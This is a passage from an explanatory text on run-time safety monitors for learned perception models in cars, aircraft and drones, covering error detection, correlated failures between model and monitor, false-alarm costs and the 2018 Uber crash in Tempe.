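It is unclear how much an image must change before it counts as unfamiliar. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38% respectively. A monitor that rejected every image brightened by a factor of 2 would discard four correct answers for each wrong one.

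The experimenters then asked how much safety a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would provide. No such detector exists, but they could simulate one because they knew where each test image came from. They paired each of three collections of familiar images (CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100, and the house numbers in SVHN) with nine sets of unfamiliar ones and tested two networks on every pair, for 54 scenarios in total.

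The perfect detector did best when the unfamiliar images showed things outside the network's categories, because the network is always wrong about them. It still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in over half of those scenarios, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed a larger share when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered, and it also rejected many correct answers.

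In service the share could be much worse. The 7% comes from test sets that deliberately include many unfamiliar images. Suppose only one image in 100 is unfamiliar, and the network gets all of those wrong, along with 7% of familiar images. In 10,000 images it makes 100 errors on unfamiliar images and 693 on familiar ones, so the perfect detector catches about 13% of the errors. Errors on unfamiliar images may well be more dangerous than ordinary ones, but a designer can't count on this kind of detector to catch most errors.

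Guérin and colleagues want developers to judge monitors by how well they catch the network's errors. Their ranking of six existing monitors on this basis differed from the ranking for spotting unfamiliar images. One of the six draws the smallest box that contains the features of the training images and rejects anything outside it. A simple version caught 75% of the network's errors on average, and about a third of the answers it rejected were correct. Building the box without the training images that the network had misclassified raised the share of errors caught to 77%. Newer work also targets errors directly. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) concerns detectors that miss safety-critical objects, and *TRIM* (2026) monitors 3D object detectors using statistics of their internal activity over time.

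### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tried several monitors together on a more realistic task. They trained a small network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft, using 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways, and tested it on 2,212 pictures of 79 others. The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images, by a strict standard that included boxes that overlapped the runway imprecisely.

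The first monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. The second measured four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixels are) and rejected any image with an extreme value. The third drew boxes around the network's internal features, much as in the earlier study. The percentages in this table are calculated from the published rates.

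| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Network wrong on rejected images | Network wrong on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | n/a | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues point out that the three monitors together caught about half of the errors but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors. The position monitor and the image-property monitor were hardly better than chance at picking out the network's mistakes. The internal monitor was clearly better, though most of the answers it rejected were correct.

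When the experimenters damaged the images, the image-property monitor caught far more errors, often by rejecting everything. With a medium amount of defocus blur, the network was still right on 58% of the images, but the monitor accepted none of them. Rejecting images from a badly out-of-focus camera is reasonable. However, the monitor let through about 85% of the errors caused by a medium amount of blur that imitates frosted glass, presumably because that blur changes the four properties less. The network was wrong on 82% of the noisiest images, and the internal monitor caught only about one in seventeen of those errors.

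These were simple monitors on a small network, and better ones may exist. Still, Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Catching errors and preventing accidents

An image-by-image test counts a detected error as a success even if the monitor catches it after the car has hit someone. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, show how much this can matter. In a driving simulator, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a trained detector had to trigger the brakes. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels. Their monitor stopped the car if the image's contrast fell too low or the detected boxes changed implausibly from one image to the next.

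The monitor caught about three quarters of the detector's errors, counted image by image, but prevented only half of the accidents. About eight of the 53 runs would have ended in a collision without it, and it prevented about four of those, so the result is very rough. The simulated car stopped instantly when told to, so a real car with the same monitor would probably have avoided fewer collisions. The monitor also cut the car's driving time by 80%, assuming that each run ended the first time the car braked.

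Detection can be too slow even when it is accurate. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a system for emergency landings by drones in cities. A network labels each pixel as road, building, tree and so on. Processing the full image would take about a minute, so the network proposes landing sites from a smaller copy. The monitor then runs the same network at full resolution on just the areas around those sites, and rejects any that contain a road, building or car.

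On undamaged images, this monitor rejected 82% of the unsafe sites and 10.5% of the safe ones, and took about two seconds per image. A more elaborate version also ran the network ten times with random parts switched off, to see whether its answers varied. It rejected the same share of unsafe sites but took about 35 seconds, which may be too long for a drone with a failing battery.

In fog, the share of unsafe sites that the simple monitor rejected fell to 66%. With motion blur, it rejected 94% of unsafe sites but also half of the safe ones, so it did little to improve the final choice. Needless rejections can be dangerous because a drone that rejects every site opens its parachute wherever it is, possibly over a road. In one test with faulty pixels, the monitor that rejected the most unsafe sites improved the landings less than half as much as the simple one did.

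### Training a monitor when the right answer is unknown

In each of these tests the experimenters knew the right answers and could count errors afterwards, but a car on the road has no right answers to check its network's output against. In *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024) propose training a second network to recognise conditions in which the first one tends to fail.

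They demonstrated the method on a network that reads speed-limit signs with 98% accuracy. They started with 4,110 labelled pictures of signs and identified haze and blur as likely problems. For haze, they mixed each pixel's colour x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

The number ε sets the strength of the haze, from zero to 0.8 in their tests. They combined five levels of haze with five of blur to make 25 versions of the whole set, or 102,750 pictures. They then ran the sign reader on each version and recorded its accuracy, which was possible because they already knew the correct reading of every sign.

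Next, they chose what the car should do at each level of accuracy. It drives normally at 70% or more, limits its speed between 40% and 70%, and stops or hands over to a person below 40%. Fifteen of the 25 versions fell in the first group, seven in the second and three in the third. They gave every picture the label of its version and trained the second network to predict that label from the picture alone. It was right 92% of the time.

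The idea is attractive because the developers need the right answers only during development. But the monitor learns to recognise haze and blur rather than individual mistakes. If the reader misreads a clear picture of a 30 km/h sign as 80, the monitor has been trained to treat that picture as safe, because the reader generally does well on clear pictures. The 92% also probably overstates the monitor's performance. Vardal and colleagues tested the monitor on the levels of haze and blur it was trained on, and they shuffled the pictures before dividing them, so the training data would have included other versions of nearly every test sign. They describe the experiments as initial and want to try more realistic conditions.

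They also suggest that a monitor for continuous video could wait for several high-risk images before it raises a warning. This would avoid reacting to a single odd image, but it would delay the warning. At ten images a second, waiting for five images instead of one adds 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 15 m/s travels another 6 metres. The car in the earlier braking example needed 26.3 metres to stop.

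### Who defines the safe boundary

The limits of 70% and 40% determine when the car slows down. Vardal and colleagues assumed both for the demonstration, though they say a safety analysis of the whole vehicle should supply such numbers. They acknowledge that different limits would change how many dangers the monitor misses and how many false warnings it gives. A limit of 70% seems lenient for normal driving, since it allows the car to misread three signs in ten.

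In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) propose that systems engineers and safety experts write the boundary as an explicit rule, from which software generates the monitor. In their example, any object that a pedestrian detector has classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of the images while it stays in that range. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector, so speed wasn't a problem.

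In 100 ordinary simulated scenes, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult ones with rain, glare, fog and partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed to meet the requirement 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. With so few failures, the true share it catches could be as low as about 79%. In one failure it caught, low sun blinded the camera for 1.5 seconds and a pedestrian vanished from the detector's output. The monitor raised the alarm because it had been tracking the pedestrian at close range, and they couldn't have left the scene so quickly.

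In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. A simulator can check that rule because it has a record of which objects are pedestrians. A car on the road would need another way to recognise pedestrians, which is the problem the detector was meant to solve. The existing rule has a similar gap. It applies only to objects that the detector has already classified as pedestrians, so it can't be violated when the detector fails to detect someone at all.

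The number of quantities in a boundary largely determines whether anyone can check it. The braking boundary has two, the gap and the speed, and an engineer can draw it on paper. The pendulum had four, and Nesti and colleagues had to sample points around the edge. The approach limits in the runway study have six:

| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
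| Vertical path angle | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Sideways path angle | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | −10° to 10° |

A pilot can review this table and object to a number, and a program can enforce it in a few lines. Even one of Vardal and colleagues' small pictures, at 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, contains 3,072 numbers, which is too many for a table like this. Developers therefore derive the boundary from the training data, or reduce the image to a few properties first. Four properties such as brightness are easy to check, but a picture with a lorry parked on the runway could have normal values for all of them.

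People can also disagree about a boundary after they have written it down. Dario and colleagues compared the training images in a public runway collection with the approach limits, found that only 64% were inside, and removed the rest before training. Without this check, the network would have been trained on thousands of images from outside its declared domain, and a detector fitted to those images would have treated them as normal.

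### Narrower domains and extra sensors

Supporters of monitors can reasonably reply to these results that a designer can make danger easier to recognise by restricting where the car drives or adding sensors to the camera. In a narrow operational domain, ordinary images vary less, so an unusual one stands out more. A detector calibrated only on daylight can reject a dark image at once, while one calibrated on day and night has to accept it. Extra sensors can also let a monitor measure distances instead of interpreting images. On a fenced-off track where nobody should be walking, a radar monitor can stop the vehicle for any solid object without identifying it.

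The position and attitude monitor in the runway study is a fair test of part of this reply. It enforced a narrow domain and assumed that sensors other than the camera, such as GPS, were available. Yet the results above show that leaving the domain was a very poor sign that the network had made a mistake. Most of the errors happened inside the domain, where the monitor was not designed to act. The monitor is still worth having, because the developers' evidence about the network applies only inside the domain.

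That domain also required clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a fully visible runway. The monitor checked none of these conditions, because the images came with the aircraft's position but no record of the weather. A narrow domain helps only if the system can detect when it has left it. A real aircraft could get some of the missing information from weather reports and instruments, but detecting whether something is hiding part of the runway would require analysing the image.

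Extra information was more useful in the drone study, where the monitor examined the proposed landing sites in more detail than the main system had time for. Guérin and colleagues found that this closer examination improved safety more than either of the methods they added for estimating the network's uncertainty. It gave the monitor better evidence about the hazard itself, whereas the aircraft's position is weak evidence of whether a network has found the runway.

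The same position data could be more useful in a comparison monitor. Given the aircraft's accurate position and attitude and a map of the airport, a short program could calculate where the runway should appear in the image and compare the result with the network's box. This would catch a badly misplaced box without any learned model. But the purpose of finding the runway is to work out the aircraft's position, so the monitor would already need that position from another source. It would work well until GPS was lost, which is when the aircraft would need the camera most. No map shows where pedestrians are, so the car needs a sensor that detects people or obstacles in some other way.

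## Whether the model and its monitor fail together

A sensor that detects people without the camera helps only if it still works when the camera fails, and the same is true of any monitor. Suppose a learned model fails on one demand in 10⁴, and tests show that its monitor misses one hazard in 10³. Multiplying the two figures to get one failure in 10⁷ demands for the pair is valid only if the monitor still misses one hazard in 10³ when the model has failed.

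Multiplying assumes that the monitor does as well on the model's real mistakes as it did in the tests. Engineers call this assumption independence, meaning that the monitor is no more likely to fail on a demand where the model fails than on any other.

### How far a small correlation moves the result

If one demand in 100 comes in thick fog, and half of the model's failures and half of the monitor's happen there, the model fails on 0.5% of foggy demands and the monitor on 5%. Even if fog is the only link between their failures, both fail on one foggy demand in 4,000, or about 2.5 demands per million overall. That is 25 times the rate found by multiplying their overall failure rates.

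The general formula for two components with failure probabilities p and q is:

P(both fail) = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's failures and the monitor's, which is zero if the failures are independent. In the fog example, ρ is slightly under 0.01. The table shows its effect when p is 10⁻⁴ and q is 10⁻³.

| Correlation | Probability that both fail | Share of the model's failures that the monitor misses |
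|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.4% |
| 0.01 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 32% |

A correlation of 0.1, which would count as weak in most fields, here makes the pair over 300 times worse than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some demands are harder than others, so a failure of one component is a sign that the demand is hard. To allow for this, assessors would have to know how far the same demands are hard for both components, and they typically don't.

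### Programs written separately still fail together

Engineers met this problem long before they used learned models. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority answer. Its supporters hoped that different teams would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities, working separately, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

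Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 130 joint failures.

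Shared teaching doesn't explain the result, because programs from different universities also failed together. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the University of California, Irvine, failed on all of them, though the Irvine program failed on fewer than one input in 1,000 overall. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than one.

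About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student remembered that the angle between them can be zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees.

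The experiment used one small program, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that extra versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts. Interest in the method has revived because language models can now write many versions cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Having one language model write all of them would be an obvious reason to expect shared mistakes.

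A run-time monitor is more likely to fail independently than a second version of the same program, because it does a simpler job and often uses different sensors. The experiment applies more closely to a monitor that repeats the model's task, such as a second network that detects pedestrians in the same images.

### Independence at very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show a developer that their own model and monitor fail independently at the failure rates that matter. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 10⁵ hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If they really fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and would probably see no joint failure. The tester might then conclude that the versions are independent and overstate the system's reliability by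 a factor of several hundred.

Experiments can therefore disprove independence when failures are common, as Knight and Leveson's did, but can't confirm it when failures are extremely rare. Butler and Finelli also considered replacing the independence assumption with a more general model of joint failures. They didn't think this would help, because someone would have to check that model at the same very low failure rates.

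For the pair with a 10⁻⁷ target, a tester needs about 3,000 model failures, all caught by the monitor, to show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most one in 1,000. The model takes 30 million demands to produce that many failures, and 30 million failure-free demands would be enough to test the pair as a whole. Splitting the claim into one about the model and one about the monitor therefore doesn't reduce the testing needed, unless the tester can assume that the two fail independently or has a quicker way to collect representative failures.

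### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a valid way to multiply two numbers by changing what the second one measures. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. The plant has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system had about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and much simpler, so it was at least conceivable to claim this about it.

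They call a component perfect if it would never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it ran. An assessor then estimates the probability that the monitor is imperfect, meaning that it contains at least one such fault. If p is the probability that the model fails on a demand and q is now the probability that the monitor is imperfect, then:

P(both fail) ≤ p × q

The proof takes three steps:

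1. A perfect monitor catches every failure, so the pair can fail only if the model fails and the monitor is imperfect.
2. The assessor assumes the worst about an imperfect monitor, which is that it misses every one of the model's failures.
3. The monitor either contains a fault or doesn't, and this stays the same from one demand to the next. Learning that the model failed on a particular demand therefore doesn't change the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and the assessor can multiply p by q.

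Multiplying is still valid when hard demands make both components fail, which is the usual objection to it. Fog can make a monitor fail on a given demand, but it can't put a fault into a monitor that had none. If the monitor does have a fault, the second step already assumes that it fails whenever the model does.

With p at 10⁻⁴ and q at 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁷, the same as before. But an assessor can't estimate q by counting missed hazards, because a single dangerous miss in the final tests would prove the monitor imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say its developers would then have to replace it entirely. The assessor relies instead on the monitor's simplicity, a formal specification of what it must do, a proof that the program meets that specification, and a clean test record. Littlewood and Rushby thought values of q between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ were credible, though they acknowledged that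 nobody had experience of assigning such values.

The braking monitor that compares a gap with a stopping distance could be simple enough for this treatment. The treatment does not help when the monitor is itself a trained network, because such a monitor will certainly make some mistakes. Its q is therefore 1, and the bound is no better than the model's own failure rate.

### Doubt about the two numbers

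Both p and q are an assessor's estimates, and doubt about one can raise doubt about the other. If the model fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor has reason to worry that the monitor's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, C, the probability that something common to both components causes both to fail. The bound becomes roughly C + p × q.

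In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, p is 10⁻³ and q is 10⁻², which gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁵. If both components are improved until p and q are 10⁻⁴, pq falls to 10⁻⁸, but the total is still about 10⁻⁵ because C hasn't changed. British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a probability lower than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so an assessor who follows it can't claim a total below 10⁻⁵, however good the components are.

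Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about a complex system with a simple monitor, because the two have such different designs and purposes. They replace C with an allowance for shared parts such as sensors, and they think good design can make that allowance small. The allowance matters a great deal for a vehicle. Suppose a learned driver gets into danger once in 1,000 hours and its monitor has a q of 10⁻³. Multiplying the two gives one unhandled danger in a million hours. If the driver and monitor share a radar that fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the radar adds ten times that risk.

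Assessors can also state how confident they are in each number. Littlewood and Rushby quote a rule from related work, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that q is below 10⁻³ can be 85% confident that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 10⁷. The rule doesn't require the two beliefs to be independent, but the assessor can't be more confident in the result than in the less certain claim.

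An Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a monitor. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever appeared healthier. The selected computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. Two engines lost power because their tanks ran dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both control computers had failed. The mistaken assessment that the selected computer was healthy therefore disabled both the pumping and the alarm.

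### Unwanted interventions

Littlewood and Rushby think the A340's designers probably suppressed that alarm to avoid false ones. A good model keeps missed hazards rare, because a monitor can miss a hazard only when the model has created one. But it doesn't prevent false alarms, which a monitor can raise even when the model is working correctly.

The rate of false alarms is therefore at most the rate at which an imperfect monitor would produce them, multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, plus an allowance for shared parts. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that a q of 10⁻³ is enough for missed hazards, but that false alarms with serious consequences may call for 10⁻⁶. A q of 10⁻³ may again be enough if tests without a false alarm show that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise one.

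A perfect monitor also doesn't help if engineers specified the wrong check. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instruments went blank for a time. The monitor had worked as specified. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a monitored property matches the real danger better on some demands than on others, so an assessor has to measure the mismatch as a failure rate and can't include it in the claim of perfection.

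### When a better model makes a less safe vehicle

Most monitors in cars are imperfect, so the number of accidents they prevent depends on which mistakes the model makes. Retraining changes those mistakes, and it can make the vehicle less safe even if the model makes fewer dangerous errors. In a hypothetical example, a model makes 100 dangerous errors a year and its monitor catches 90% of them, which leaves 10 accidents. After retraining, the model makes 40 dangerous errors a year, but the same monitor catches only 70% of them, which leaves 12 accidents.

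This could happen if the monitor handles obstacles straight ahead well and those approaching from the side badly. At first the model makes 90 errors with obstacles ahead and 10 with obstacles from the side. Retraining cuts errors with obstacles ahead to 28, because these obstacles are common in the training data, but it also slightly changes how the model takes corners, which raises errors with obstacles from the side to 12. A fall in the monitor's success rate doesn't by itself make the vehicle less safe. If retraining had removed errors without adding any that the monitor can't handle, accidents would have stayed at 10 or fallen.

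Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the CARLA driving simulator. An end-to-end network that had learned by trial and error drove a car through a city at up to 50 km/h. The monitor was a hand-written program that used lidar, a sensor the network didn't have. It compared two successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching each object, and braked hard if the gap was too small for that speed.

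The experimenters saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random variations. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The experimenters then replayed the same actions with the monitor on, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash, so it could prevent crashes but not cause them. They counted earlier alerts as false alarms and ignored them, because braking early could have changed the trip and removed the hazard they wanted to study.

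In normal traffic, with 30 pedestrians and 15 other vehicles in the city, the five versions performed as follows:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Share of crashes that the monitor prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 69% | 0.205 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 72% | 0.151 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |

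The monitor made every version safer, and the car was much safer at the end of training than at the start. But the monitor did worst with the best driver. The second and fifth versions, which crashed least on their own, show the problem most clearly:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor, stage 2 → stage 5 | Share prevented | Crashes per km with the monitor | Change with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
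| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 | +4% |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 | +14% |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 | +18% |
| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 | +14% |

In all four conditions, extra training made the network safer on its own but raised the car's crash rate when the monitor was in use. The 4% rise in normal traffic could easily be chance, but the larger rises in heavier traffic are harder to attribute to chance. An assessor who had measured the monitor at stage 2 and assumed it would do equally well at stage 5 would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across the four conditions, but the actual average was 0.174.

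Without its monitor, the simulated car crashed every few kilometres at best, and all five versions came from a single course of training. Terrosi and colleagues offer the experiment as proof that the effect can happen outside theory. They don't claim that it is common or that their numbers apply to real vehicles. They also ask whether the effect would get worse if developers used the monitor's alerts to train the network. That seems plausible, because the network would learn to avoid exactly the mistakes that the monitor already catches.

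### Mobileye's case for two separate subsystems

Mobileye relies on independence between subsystems to reduce the amount of driving data it needs. One subsystem of its driverless system perceives the road using only cameras, and another using only radar and lidar. Mobileye argues that separating the sensors makes the subsystems more independent, and that the probability of the system missing a critical object is the product of the probabilities that each subsystem misses it.

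Mobileye's *True Redundancy* contrasts this with the common approach of combining all the sensor data before building a picture of the surroundings. It estimates that validating a combined system takes hundreds of millions of hours of data, and as many again after each software update, while each of Mobileye's subsystems needs only tens of thousands. The subsystems need less data because the miss rates of independent subsystems multiply. Directly demonstrating a rate of one dangerous miss in 10⁸ hours takes about 300 million failure-free hours. Two independent subsystems can meet the same target with one miss in 10⁴ hours each, which takes about 30,000 hours to show.

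Two subsystems with different sensors should share fewer failures than two camera networks, because low sun can blind a camera and leave a radar unaffected. But the calculation requires almost complete independence. If each hour counts as one trial, a correlation of 0.01 between the subsystems' failures would produce a joint miss about once in a million hours, 100 times the target rate. Some causes, such as heavy snow or a child hidden behind a van, could easily affect both subsystems.

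Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested the general strategy on three-dimensional handwritten digits, using up to five flat projections of each digit to imitate different sensors. They found that networks doing the same task sometimes make correlated errors. Giving the networks different projections reduced the correlation, but not by enough to achieve the full saving in test data. Different inputs therefore don't guarantee independent errors, although errors in Mobileye's design may be less correlated than those in the experiment, because a camera image and a lidar scan have less in common than views of the same digit.

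Mobileye could look for shared failures by running both subsystems on the same drives. Engineers can investigate when only one subsystem detects a pedestrian, but if both miss the pedestrian, their outputs match and nothing prompts anyone to look. Knight and Leveson criticised an earlier proposal to test pairs of programs by checking that their answers matched, because it depends on the same assumption, that shared errors are rare. To count joint misses, Mobileye needs a separate record of what was on the road, covering enough hours of driving for joint misses to appear.

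Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy* also claims that the company can validate later updates to each subsystem on the smaller data set. Terrosi and colleagues' result is a direct reason to doubt this. An update might halve the number of pedestrians that the cameras miss, but the radar and lidar might also miss most of those that remain. Tests of the camera subsystem alone would show the improvement but not this overlap.

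### Retesting the pair

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the model and monitor together whenever the model changes, and they acknowledge that this is much more work than assessing each separately. Retraining the monitor also makes a joint assessment necessary, because it changes which of the model's errors the monitor misses. Retraining a network especially affects monitors that check its internal features, because it changes those features.

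Their replay method is a practical way to do the retest. Developers run the new model without its monitor in simulation, collect its dangerous errors, and replay each one with the monitor on. About 400 errors would be enough to estimate a miss rate of 10% to within three percentage points. But collecting them takes longer when the model is better. A model that makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours needs 400,000 simulated hours to produce 400 of them. The accuracy of the estimate also depends on whether the simulator produces the same kinds of error as real roads.

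Developers can avoid much of this work if they have strong reason to believe the monitor is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby already assume in their bound that an imperfect monitor misses every mistake the model makes, so a change in those mistakes can't make that part of the calculation worse. After retraining, developers need a new estimate of the model's failure rate but can keep the old value of q. They still have to check whether the new model creates dangers that the monitor's sensors can't detect or that its rule doesn't cover.

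## What a monitor costs in false alarms and lost performance

A monitor that never missed a hazard could still make a vehicle unusable by intervening when nothing is wrong. A monitor that checks the learned model's decisions ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects one decision in 10,000, the car brakes needlessly 3.6 times an hour, or about 25 times a week for someone who drives an hour a day. A million cars driven that much would brake needlessly 3.6 million times a day. If one in 10,000 of those interventions caused a rear-end collision, the fleet would have 360 extra crashes a day.

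Wrong rejections tend to come in bunches because one drifting plastic bag can cause several in a row, so there may be fewer separate events than wrong rejections. Even so, to limit needless interventions to one every 1,000 hours, the monitor can wrongly reject only one decision in 36 million.

Waiting for two rejections in a row reduces false alarms but also delays necessary interventions. If successive checks were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 3.6 an hour to one in about 2,800 hours. They aren't independent, so the real reduction is much smaller.

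### Moving the threshold

In the earlier braking example, the monitor had to step in at a gap of 28.7 metres. Here, the radar's readings scatter around the true gap with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The network drives well and always starts to brake by the time the gap is 32.7 metres, which leaves 4 metres to spare. The designer can add a margin to the monitor's threshold to allow for the radar's errors. The table shows the chance of each kind of monitor error at a single check.

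| Margin added to the threshold | Chance of failing to act at 28.7 m | Chance of a needless intervention at 32.7 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 50% | 0.003% |
| 1 m | 16% | 0.1% |
| 2 m | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 0.1% | 16% |

The best margin depends on how common and how harmful each error is. If the network brakes too late on one approach in 10,000, and a missed hazard does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless stop, the 1-metre margin does the least total harm of the four. With that margin, the monitor fails to act on time in 16% of real emergencies, but emergencies are so rare that a more cautious setting would cause more harm through needless stops than it would prevent.

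A more accurate radar reduces errors far more than a better threshold does. If the radar's error has a standard deviation of half a metre and the margin is 2 metres, both error rates fall to 0.003%. With the same monitor, a network that habitually brakes at the last safe moment will set off more false alarms than one that brakes earlier.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test operator was in the driver's seat. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

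| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification alternates between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The software classifies her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | The classification returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
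| 1.2 | 43 mph | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | The suppression ends, an alert sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Uber's engineers also hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

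Uber deliberately built in the pause at 1.2 seconds because it worried that the software would detect hazards that didn't exist and make extreme manoeuvres in response. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second, the software held back for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although no alert sounded during that second. Afterwards, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not if it would merely make the impact less severe.

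A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 m/s² from the 1.2-second mark would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20 mph. But even without the pause, the limit on how fast braking could build up would have kept the impact speed above 30 mph. The pause and the limit made needless braking gentler, but they also weakened braking when it was needed.

Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking were the nearest thing in the car to an independent monitor, but they switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit had no way to rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The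 simulation assumed ideal sensors, which is generous, but a track test by Thatcham Research with the same model of car and a dummy also found that the braking either prevented the impact or greatly reduced its speed.

Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars about five months earlier. The remaining operator was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. She had needed three seconds to take control when the software sounded an alert earlier in the trip, so an alert at the start of the suppressed second would probably have come too late.

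The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. It accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable while software is under development and false alarms are expected, but found that withholding emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made the tests riskier.

The crash shows how false alarms can lead engineers to weaken a safety function and rely on another layer of protection to compensate, in this case a person who was distracted. It does not show a separate run-time monitor failing, because the suppressed braking was part of the main driving software. If anything, the Volvo results favour having a separate monitor.

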